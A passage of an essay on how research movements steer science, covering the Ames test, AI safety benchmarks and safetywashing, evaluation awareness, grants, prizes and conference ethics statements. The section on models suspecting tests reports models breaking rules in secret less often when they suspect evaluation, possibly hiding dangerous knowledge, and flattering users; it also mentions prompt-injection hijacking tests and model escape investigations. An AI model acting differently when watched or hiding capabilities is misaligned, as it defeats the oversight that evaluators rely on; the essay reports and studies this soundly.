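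Sixty or seventy major companies were using the Ames test by 1976, while legislators were still discussing whether to require such tests. Companies had a selfish reason to use it, since they could drop a dangerous product before spending millions on it. According to Ames, DuPont decided not to produce two propellants because they caused mutations in *Salmonella*. This was a change in conduct, but a cheaper one than withdrawing a product already on sale.

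Governments also acted on some results. Japan banned the food preservative furylfuramide. In the United States, Arlene Blum and Ames reported in 1977 that Tris, a flame retardant in children's pyjamas, was a powerful mutagen. It caused kidney cancer in animal experiments, and the government banned Tris-treated clothing that April. But when Blum bought about 20 pairs of pyjamas that summer, around a third still contained Tris, and half contained a very similar chemical. Manufacturers removed the second chemical only after she wrote another paper.

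Regulators later made the test routine. *Regulatory genotoxicity* reports that Japan's Industrial Safety and Health Act required it for new chemicals. The US agencies that regulate drugs and pesticides use tests for genetic damage. *In honor of Dr. Bruce Ames* (2026) describes the test as part of global standards for safety testing.

The Ames test predicted cancer less well than early results suggested. In *Detection of carcinogens as mutagens in the Salmonella/microsome test* (McCann, Ames and colleagues, 1975), it detected 156 of 174 known carcinogens, or 90%, and few of the chemicals believed to be harmless gave a positive result. *Prediction of chemical carcinogenicity in rodents from in vitro genetic toxicity assays* (1987) compared the Ames test and three other laboratory tests with two-year animal studies of 73 chemicals. Each of the four tests agreed with the animal results for only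 about 60% of the chemicals. In a companion paper, *Comparative evaluation of genetic toxicity patterns of carcinogens and noncarcinogens* (Tennant, Spalding and colleagues, 1987), the Ames test detected only about half of the carcinogens.

The bacteria had not changed, but the chemicals had. Many of the carcinogens known in 1975 were powerful ones that damage DNA directly, whereas the later sample contained more that work in other ways. Harry Rubin, a virologist at Berkeley, had warned in 1976 that hormones, for example, can cause cancer without any sign of mutation. Suppose that a test detects 90% of carcinogens that damage DNA and 10% of those that do not. If a share $m$ of the carcinogens in a sample damage DNA, the test will detect a share

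$$0.9m + 0.1(1-m)$$

This is 90% if all of them damage DNA and 50% if half of them do. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a test can do very well on the examples its makers know and badly on new ones. A more recent paper, *Ames test study designs for nitrosamine mutagenicity testing*, puts the test's agreement with animal studies between 77% and about 90%, depending on the type of chemical.

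Meanwhile, the society made little progress towards its founders' goal. *Heritable hazards of smoking* (Bline, Dearfield and colleagues, 2020) reports that attention moved from germ cells to cancer by the mid-1970s, partly because germ-cell tests were difficult and expensive and partly because the Ames test had arrived. As of 2020, no national or international agency had declared any substance a human germ-cell mutagen. Marchetti, Douglas and Yauk (2020), in *A Return to the Origin of the EMGS*, found that scientists still disagreed after fifty years about whether such substances exist, although many chemicals cause inherited changes in laboratory rodents. Regulators still rarely see the relevant tests because, as *An evaluation of the utility of blood concentration of somatic mutagens* notes, laboratories seldom run them.

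This does not prove that the Ames test distracted the field from a real danger, since the danger may be small. A study of the children of atomic bomb survivors also did not detect an increase in mutations. But Bline and colleagues think the lack of declared mutagens more likely reflects poor testing, and they consider tobacco smoke a likely culprit. Either way, the cheap test made cancer much easier to study than inheritance, so scientists mostly studied cancer, as Muller had feared.

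A movement that builds a good test cannot control what other people find with it, and this test also produced results that its early supporters did not like. Scientists who applied it to food found mutagens in many edible plants and in fried hamburgers. Ames concluded that tiny amounts of synthetic chemicals were a minor cause of cancer compared with smoking and poor diet, and he campaigned against Proposition 65, a California law that imposed strict new rules on users of chemicals. Environmentalists who had praised him felt betrayed, and industry representatives gladly quoted him.

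### Benchmarks for AI safety

The safety community has tried to repeat the successful part of this story. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks, who later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues released ETHICS, which describes everyday situations and asks a model to judge them morally. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Both gave researchers a new problem on which models scored low, which is attractive in a field that rewards improvement.

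TruthfulQA looked especially promising because getting a better score seemed to require a new method rather than a bigger model. In the original experiments, people answered 94% of the questions truthfully, while the best model answered 58% truthfully. Making models bigger was the field's usual remedy, but larger models generally did worse because they had learned more human misconceptions.

Later benchmarks focused more on behaviour and misuse. MACHIAVELLI (2023) puts a model in text-based adventure games and records how often it seeks power or harms other characters. HarmBench (2024) measures how often attacks trick a model into helping with something harmful. Its companion WMDP tests a model for knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. Researchers use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. Apollo Research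 built tests of deception that give a model a goal and a chance to pursue it by misleading the people in charge.

Some of these tests spread well beyond the safety community. TruthfulQA was one of the six tests in the best-known public ranking of open models, which the company Hugging Face ran in 2023 and 2024, so thousands of models received a score on it. Elon Musk's company xAI has reported its models' results on WMDP. These results show that developers changed their methods by adopting the tests, but not that they cared about deception or weapons, or that their models became safer.

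### The safetywashing study

If bigger and better-trained models automatically score higher on a safety benchmark, a company can present ordinary commercial progress as progress on safety, a practice called safetywashing. Ren and colleagues, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, tested how many benchmarks allow it.

They first gave each model a single score for its general capabilities. They took 26 chat models and their results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and arranged the results in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most.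 If $PC_1$ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model $i$ is

$$(B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. It ranged from 4.85 for a large model from the French company Mistral to −7.56 for a very small one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Next, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, counting a higher result as safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's correlation, which for $n$ models without ties is

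$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If four models have the same order in both rankings, $\rho$ is 100%. If the top two swap places, it is 80%, and if the order is completely reversed, it is −100%. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

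| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgement of everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Attacks on HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests under attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
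| MACHIAVELLI | Avoidance of harm in adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy test | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capabilities. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what people consider right, and more knowledgeable models usually do this better. But a model that can identify the right answer will not necessarily act on it, and more capable models were more likely to flatter users by agreeing with them. TruthfulQA seemed promising in 2021 because bigger models did not score higher on it, but by 2024 they generally did.

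Even two scores for the same property can behave differently. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they predicted a 70% chance of rain. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence $c$ and is right a share $a$ of the time, this equals

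$$(a-c)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The first part of the Brier score measures calibration, but the second shrinks as a model's accuracy nears 100%. A model with 60% confidence that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model with 85% confidence that is right 95% of the time is less well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.0575. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that keeps only the first part had a correlation of 20.1%.

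Ren and colleagues also found that warnings do not prevent misuse of benchmarks. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions with a clear answer, which its creators meant only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Results on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety. The study recommends that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capabilities.

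The study's sample of 26 models is small. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 68% for a measured correlation of 40%, and from about 63% to 92% for one of 82%. Many of the models are related, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The top of the table is still fairly secure, but a benchmark near the 40% line could belong on either side of it. Some of the researchers also had a stake in the results, since Hendrycks had worked on ETHICS, MACHIAVELLI, HarmBench and WMDP. Three of those four did well, although the poor result for ETHICS suggests that he and his colleagues did not simply protect their own work.

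The correlations are also easy to overinterpret. WMDP correlates with capabilities almost as strongly as any test in the study, but negatively. It is hard to use for safetywashing because bigger models do worse on it, but a model can also do well by knowing very little about anything. Ren and colleagues themselves point out that if truthfulness really improves as models grow, that is good news and a reason to work on something else.

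Ren and colleagues are less convincing when they dismiss research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. They found that scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions used in this research, had a 77.7% correlation with capabilities. But an oversight experiment can hold the model fixed and measure whether a non-expert reaches the right answer with its help, and in that case the correlation across models does not matter. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon rules like holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. GPQA's history supports them, because AI companies now use it mainly to advertise how capable their models are.

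Some of the same researchers followed their own advice in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. It first uses neutral prompts to elicit a model's beliefs, then pressures the model to say something else. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is mistaken but not dishonest. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, a kind of separation that TruthfulQA had failed to maintain.

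### Time horizons

The safety community's most influential recent measure makes no attempt to be independent of capabilities. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. It paid skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long they took. It then had models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve for the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$:

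$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length $t$ at which the chance of success is 50%. In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

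People outside the field understand hours more easily than a percentage on MMLU, and the scale has no maximum. In practice it is limited because somebody must pay experts to spend days on each long task, so measurement is becoming slower and more expensive just as models improve faster. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, and real jobs are often less clearly defined, so the figure does not mean that the model can replace an employee for 27 hours.

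The time horizon measures only capabilities by the standard of the safetywashing study, and a company can boast about it. It is useful for safety as a warning to people who have to decide when stronger precautions are due. AI companies and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute now test for dangerous abilities before many major releases, using methods that a few safety researchers were still inventing in 2022. Benchmarks have therefore greatly changed what AI researchers study and how they study it. Their effect on conduct depends on whether anyone has agreed beforehand to act on a bad result.

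### When the model suspects a test

Being observed did not affect how Ames's bacteria grew, but language models can pick up clues that they are in a test, such as an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. For a random pair of one test transcript and one real transcript, the best model rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group.

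Models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which can change the results. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research varied how strongly models suspected a test, and found that models broke rules in secret less often when they suspected one. A low rate of bad behaviour may therefore partly reflect suspicion. By December 2026 the problem had become acute. That month the AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases when the institute tested it.

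Researchers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work, but models are also getting better at telling tests from real use. In another approach, Anthropic used interpretability in 2025 to find and suppress patterns inside a model that were linked to the idea of being tested. When it ran the test again, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Tests of ability are less affected by a model recognizing a test than tests of honesty are, because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks. But a model could still hide dangerous knowledge and be wrongly judged safe.

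## Grants and prizes

University researchers raise much of their money through grants, so a donor who wants them to study AI risk can offer to fund that work. Whether the offer succeeds depends on how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies, and the best estimate of that amount comes from medical research.

### The price of a small change of topic

NIH, the American funder that enforced the recombinant DNA guidelines, awards most of its grants through open competitions in which scientists propose their own projects. It also issues targeted calls, which reserve money for a chosen subject. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate what it costs to make scientists change what they study.

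To measure how close a call is to a scientist's past work, Myers used an algorithm from the US National Library of Medicine that compares the topics in two documents. If $\lambda_{j,a}$ is how heavily document $a$ features topic $j$, and $f_j$ is how common the topic is in all documents, the similarity of $a$ and $b$ is

$$\text{Sim}(a,b)=\sum_j \frac{\lambda_{j,a}\,\lambda_{j,b}}{f_j}$$

Dividing by $f_j$ gives rare topics more weight. A shared topic that occurs in one document in 1,000 counts a hundred times as much as an equally prominent one that occurs in one document in ten. Two scientists who both study Zika virus therefore score as much closer than two who both study cells.

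Myers looked at about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call for grant applications. Scientists applied in only about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs. In checks in Myers's online appendix, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past papers drew another 12 to 24 applications per 10,000 pairs, while a call offering one standard deviation more money drew another 2 to 5. Similarity mattered most for scientists already doing almost exactly what the call asked for. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

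If a call requires scientists to change topic, they will apply only if they can expect to win more than in an open competition, so the difference is roughly the price of getting them to switch. Myers concludes that it takes about four times as much expected funding to get scientists to take on an average project instead of one that is a standard deviation closer to their last. The appendix gives the example of a team that has tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. The closer project would be a dengue vaccine for monkeys, and the average one a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Most people would call these the same subject, and a specialist in computer vision who took up AI safety in 2015 had to move much further.

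The estimate may overstate how much money it takes just to get scientists to change topic. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", so some of the money may compensate scientists for working on subjects they find unattractive. But a donor to AI safety in 2015 had to make up for both the change of topic and the subject's lack of appeal. Myers also found that more productive scientists applied to the targeted calls, which may more than offset the extra cost.

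Changing topic should be cheaper in machine learning than in biomedicine. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000, while a machine-learning researcher can use the same computer for a new subject. But there are other obstacles. Undark (2025) describes a study of about 30 million papers and patents in which scientists faced a penalty for moving outside their area of expertise. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a similar penalty even among applicants to doctoral programmes, though a recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of it. If that also holds for safety, introducing a newcomer to the right people may help more than a larger grant.

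### Money for AI safety

The first open competition for grants on AI safety followed the Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million, and nearly 300 teams applied. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced that July that FLI had picked 37 of them to share about $7 million. The winners included senior people from outside the safety community, such as Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Francesca Rossi, then president of IJCAI, a large AI conference. Other winners, such as MIRI, had worried about advanced AI for years.

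Open Philanthropy paid $1,186,000 of the total because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It reviewed the results after a year and a half. Recipients had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops, and the money had supported one of the first safety workshops at ICML. Four projects seemed especially likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising and probably would not have happened without the grants. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community who might well have done similar work anyway.

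The review also raised a worry that some researchers had relabeled their existing work as safety research without changing it. Open Philanthropy had helped fund the grants and had no obvious reason to invent this problem. Myers's results suggest why it would arise. Many of the projects had about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. If even a small change of direction is expensive, grants that small will mostly attract researchers who already wanted to change and researchers who don't intend to.

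Small grants may also have put off some of the researchers FLI most needed. Expert reviewers favoured requests below $100,000, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Few of the winners worked on deep learning, which was about to dominate the field.

Later grants were much larger. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley, and in 2018 it began funding doctoral students in machine learning. Its most ambitious grant, $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, was an attempt to influence OpenAI's conduct and came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy. But in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021. The grant had been large for a non-profit laboratory, but it gave Open Philanthropy little influence over a company with a customer and investor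 as big as Microsoft.

Companies then became donors too. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants and told applicants they needed no experience in alignment. Five months later, it broke up the team behind the programme. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, set up an AI Safety Fund with philanthropists in late 2023. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at over $10 million and says the latest recipients were chosen from more than 100 proposals. The recipients included the universities of Toronto and Illinois and SecureBio, a non-profit that already worked on catastrophic risks from biology.

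Governments have also funded safety research. Open Philanthropy's review reports that Stuart Russell persuaded the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to include language similar to the Future of Life Institute's in one of its calls for proposals. In 2023 NSF launched a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, half of it funded by Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation. The partnership let a safety donor reach professors through a funder they already knew, whose grants count towards promotion.

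In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund backed by governments, philanthropists and companies. By early 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million and chosen about 60 projects. It sought people from other fields, including complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. Canada's government gave the research programme of its AI safety institute to CIFAR, which had paid for the early deep learning meetings.

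Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research in 2025, before changing its name to Coefficient Giving. Its university grants can now fund a small research group. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports $412,500 over two years for a project on safer AI agents. That is more than three times the typical annual budget in 2015. Poupart became known for his work in mainstream reinforcement learning.

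Much larger sums still go to specialist safety organisations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a non-profit that had investigated the escape of OpenAI's test models. Grants have brought some mainstream professors into the subject, but they have also built up separate organisations whose staff never had to change topic.

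### Prizes for past work

A prize costs much less than a research programme and brings its winner attention. The National Academies' *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* distinguishes recognition prizes, such as the Nobel, from awards meant to induce new work. The research organisation Rethink Priorities points out that the "Grand Challenges" for poorer countries, despite their name, resemble grants more than prizes.

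Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined what happens to a topic after somebody wins a recognition prize for it. They linked 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. A topic counted as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it. They matched each prizewinning topic with five from the same discipline that had not won a prize but had grown similarly over the previous ten years. They matched on papers, citations, the standing of leading scientists, and the numbers of existing, new and star scientists.

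For each of the ten years after the prize, they calculated the growth gap

$$\Delta_t = \log Y_t - \log \widetilde{Y}_t$$

where $Y_t$ is, for example, the number of papers on the prizewinning topic in year $t$, and $\widetilde{Y}_t$ is the average for the five matched topics. A gap of zero means that the two have grown equally. After ten years the gap for papers was 0.335. Because these are natural logarithms, the prizewinning topics had $e^{0.335} - 1$, or 39.8%, more papers than their matches.

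Prizewinning topics also attracted 36.7% more newcomers than the matched topics. Nearly half of all newcomers were publishing for the first time, whereas in the study by Azoulay and colleagues, almost everyone who entered a field after a star's death was experienced. Prizewinning topics also had 47.4% more star scientists, defined as the most-cited 5% in the discipline. If prizes caused even half of this difference, they would be a cheap way to attract the people a minority finds hardest to recruit.

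More grant money does not seem to explain the growth. Among 2,853 topics with NIH funding, Jin and colleagues found that prizewinning topics had received no more NIH money than matched topics before the prize, and that their funding stayed roughly flat afterward. Other funders may have behaved differently.

Jin and colleagues do not claim that the prizes caused the growth. Prize committees don't choose at random, and they may recognise a breakthrough before it shows up in the number of papers or citations. Two topics can grow identically for ten years even though experts already know that only one of them has a future. Other events can also drive growth after a prize. Research on neural networks grew enormously after the Turing Award for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun was announced in 2019, but the award deserves little credit for this because ChatGPT appeared in the same period. Even among prizewinning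 topics, only 60% outgrew their own matches.

Growth was greater after prizes for recent research and after prizes within a single discipline, but was only weakly associated with prize money. A conference's best-paper award fits this pattern, since it honours new work in one field and usually pays very little. In 2025 ICLR gave one to a study of why safety training is so easy to undo, which found that the training mostly affects the first few words of a model's answer. Students can see from such an award that a safety paper can win the field's own honours. The safety community can't buy one, because the award's value depends on the judges being independent.

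### Contests for new work

A contest pays only for results, and entrants don't need a professorship or a record of earlier grants. The Royal Agricultural Society of England ran annual contests for farm machinery and other inventions from 1839 to 1939. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, found that the prizes greatly increased the number of entries and also improved the quality of patents in the same areas. The effect was especially clear in the years when the society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule, so it can't be explained just by the society choosing technologies that were already taking off. Medals had a larger effect than cash, probably because they helped winners sell their machines.

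The inventors were competing to improve products they could sell afterwards, whereas contests in AI safety often ask for work that has no other buyer. In January 2022 Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief steals it and holds a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but if people trained it by rewarding answers that matched what they saw on screen, it may have learned to report what the camera shows. Entrants had to propose a training method that would work in every case the organisers could think of.

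The contest drew 197 proposals in about six weeks. The centre awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000, although nobody solved the problem. The centre had also hoped that entrants would learn to think about its research, and several winners were already in the safety community or later joined it. The contest was much less effective at reaching established machine-learning researchers. The organisers advertised mainly on the community's own forums, and even a clever objection to a thought experiment about a vault is hard to turn into a conference paper.

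Other researchers did take up the question in a form that suited conferences. In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues at Berkeley published a method for finding a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question in its internal workings, without relying on what it writes, and ICLR accepted the paper. One co-author, Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written "Concrete Problems", so the idea had not spread very far from the safety community. The effect of the prize also cannot be separated from that of the center's long report on the problem, published a month before the contest.

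The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran later in 2022, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually do better, so the organisers thought such tasks might reveal faults that progress would not fix. Mainstream researchers already knew how to make tasks for testing models. The organisers offered up to $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000. They received fewer than 100 entries and awarded eleven prizes, all of the lowest value, $5,000, because no entry met their standard for a larger one.

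The contest, which awarded $55,000 in prizes, nevertheless reached the mainstream quickly. Two Stanford researchers who won with a task about negation published a longer study of the problem in 2023, with several colleagues who had not entered. Google researchers tested all eleven winning tasks on bigger models, trained with five times as much computing. Performance kept falling with model size on only four of them. On six it fell and then recovered, so scale eventually solved much of what the contest had found. OpenAI used one of the tasks in its report on GPT-4 to show that the model had overcome the problem. Outsiders continued the work partly because they wanted to prove that bigger models were still better.

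SafeBench, a contest for new safety benchmarks, had prizes worth $250,000. The Center for AI Safety opened it in March 2024 with money from Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, and announced eight winners in April 2025. Three received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each. Two of the $50,000 prizes went to AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, which tests whether hidden instructions in an email or a web page can hijack an AI agent, and Cybench, from Stanford, which tests hacking skills. AI companies and government testers have used both.

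These are the established researchers that the safety community wanted to reach, but the prize probably did little to recruit them. AgentDojo came out about three months after the contest opened, so the team must have started earlier or worked very fast. The team could also publish it at NeurIPS whether or not it won. For them SafeBench was closer to a recognition prize than a contest, though it may have persuaded some people who did not win to build benchmarks. The five smaller awards went partly to people who had worked on safety for years.

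### What draws in established researchers

Contests offer little to researchers who run a laboratory. The prize on eliciting latent knowledge paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal, and a professor can't hire a student on a small chance of winning more. Students and independent researchers risk less by entering, and organisers can see their work before offering them a job. Established researchers enter mainly when they can submit a paper they would have written anyway.

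Multi-year grants have the best record of bringing mainstream researchers into safety. Dietterich and Rossi took up safety projects with grants in 2015, and professors who win NSF or Coefficient Giving money today can support students for long enough to finish a paper or two. The grants work partly because they require only a small change of topic, as when a specialist in reinforcement learning studies safe reinforcement learning. Given Myers's results, funders would be unwise to expect a much larger change from one grant. Grants may still change the field through the students, who write their first papers on safety and so don't have to switch topics.

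Recognition prizes might work even better, if Jin and colleagues' figures at least partly reflect a causal effect. But a prize can only reward work that someone has already funded, so it cannot replace grants.

Most of this money has changed what researchers study. SafeBench and some of the grants also changed how researchers work, by paying for tests that others now use. Grants have rarely changed rules or conduct, because the companies that build the most powerful AI models don't need grant money, unlike the biologists who relied on NIH funding.

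### Dependence on a few funders

One well-placed person could have a large effect on the early field. Dario Amodei sat on the review panel for the 2015 grants and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced and four received money. Open Philanthropy thinks those four would probably have been rejected without his support. If so, one reviewer changed the outcome for about a tenth of the winners. Even if his judgement was excellent, a field with dozens of independent funders would have given the proposals he disliked another chance.

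Funding that comes from a few donors can also stop suddenly. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became one of the largest new donors to AI safety and committed about $160 million across all its causes in its first months. FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and some recipients never received the money it had promised them.

If scientists change direction only slightly even for a great deal of money, as Myers's findings suggest, a donor can't remake an established department as it likes. The danger that a donor will set the research agenda is greater for new organisations, because the donor can choose which of them exist. Coefficient Giving has moved further towards funding new organisations with *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". A professor whose proposal fails can at least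 go back to NSF, but a founder with one possible funder has good reason to propose what that funder already believes in.

The remedy is more funders, and governments have begun to fund some of the research. However, much of the new private money comes from the industry being studied. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, both invested early in Anthropic. Stan reports that the next wave of safety funding, which the article puts at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies going public. Donors who gain when AI companies grow may hesitate to pay for research that would slow those companies down. Redwood's investigation of OpenAI shows that such money can pay for scrutiny, but outsiders cannot see which proposals researchers were afraid to write.

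Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on the draft quoted an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that losing the funding might not matter much, because safety research is worth less if AI stalls. That is reasonable if the technology has hit a limit, but share prices can also collapse while models keep improving, as internet companies' shares did in 2000 while the internet kept growing. Safety researchers would then lose funding they still needed.

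## Rules about what researchers must report or may release

A conference's rules affect everyone who wants to publish there, while grants and prizes affect only the researchers who apply for them. The rules affect even people who think their purpose is silly, because the organisers can reject a paper that breaks them, however good the results are.

ACL and EMNLP, two of the largest conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the part of machine learning that deals with text and speech, used to let researchers decide whether to include a section on their work's limitations. EMNLP made the section compulsory in 2022 and ACL in 2023, and almost every accepted paper has since included one. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen et al., 2026) checked the 15,944 papers that the two conferences accepted under the rule through the end of 2025. Only 95, or 0.6%, lacked the section, and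 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere. The study also collected limitations sections from 2020 until the rule began, but there were fewer than 300.

A reporting requirement can reach 99% of a field, which persuasion rarely does. But organisers with thousands of submissions can't easily check how much thought went into a required section, only that it exists. If a careless section gets a paper accepted as easily as a careful one, authors have reason to spend their time on the experiments instead, since those do affect acceptance. Authors who already cared will still write something useful, but the rest will soon learn to write the shortest section that passes.

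### The NeurIPS broader impact statement

In 2018 Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and several other computer scientists proposed in *It's Time to Do Something* that reviewers across computer science should expect papers to discuss the harm the work might do as well as the good. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) write in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that a requirement NeurIPS introduced for its 2020 conference mirrored this proposal.

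Some members of the safety community quickly got involved with the statement, though the community did not invent it. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, helped write an unofficial guide for authors. Partnership on AI's *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* records that one of them, Carolyn Ashurst, also organised a workshop on the requirement with Stuart Russell and others.

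NeurIPS told authors to include a statement on the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work, positive and negative. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply to them. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that the organisers were unclear about whether ethical concerns could lead to rejection. One page said that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, while the call for papers said that the conference might reject a submission for ethical reasons.

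*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest were just the words "Not applicable". The longest was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. It was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which won a best-paper award. About 10% of papers effectively opted out. The share was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, but 2% in applications and 1% in research on the social aspects of machine learning.

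Three quarters of the theorists wrote something although the organisers had told them they need not, which could be considered a success. But many authors wrote very little about harm. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". This crude measure probably understates the imbalance, because an author can praise a medical application without using any such word. The word "safety" appeared 202 times across all the statements, half as often as "privacy", and some of those mentions must concern ordinary matters such as road safety.

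Most authors also wrote their statements quickly. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted a paper that year. The vast majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. 16% asked somebody else for help. Some supporters of the requirement said that thinking about broader impact was the most valuable part.

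Authors had little reason to fear the ethics review that came with the requirement, because only about one in 2,400 of that year's submissions were rejected for ethical reasons. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 papers went to ethics advisers after technical reviewers had praised the work but raised an ethical concern. The chairs rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed a problematic dataset.

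Researchers may write weak statements because they lack the expertise to foresee risks, not only because they are lazy. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscientists to list the environmental, health and social risks of their proposed projects. Very few mentioned the environment, none mentioned future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they had felt "out of their depth". Applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines. A machine-learning researcher may likewise have no idea how a new optimisation method could hurt anyone. Better guidance might help such a researcher, but stricter enforcement would not help much.

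The statement also came too late. Authors write it when they submit a paper, after finishing the research. By then, an author who discovers a serious danger can only describe it or abandon months of work.

### A checklist replaces the statement

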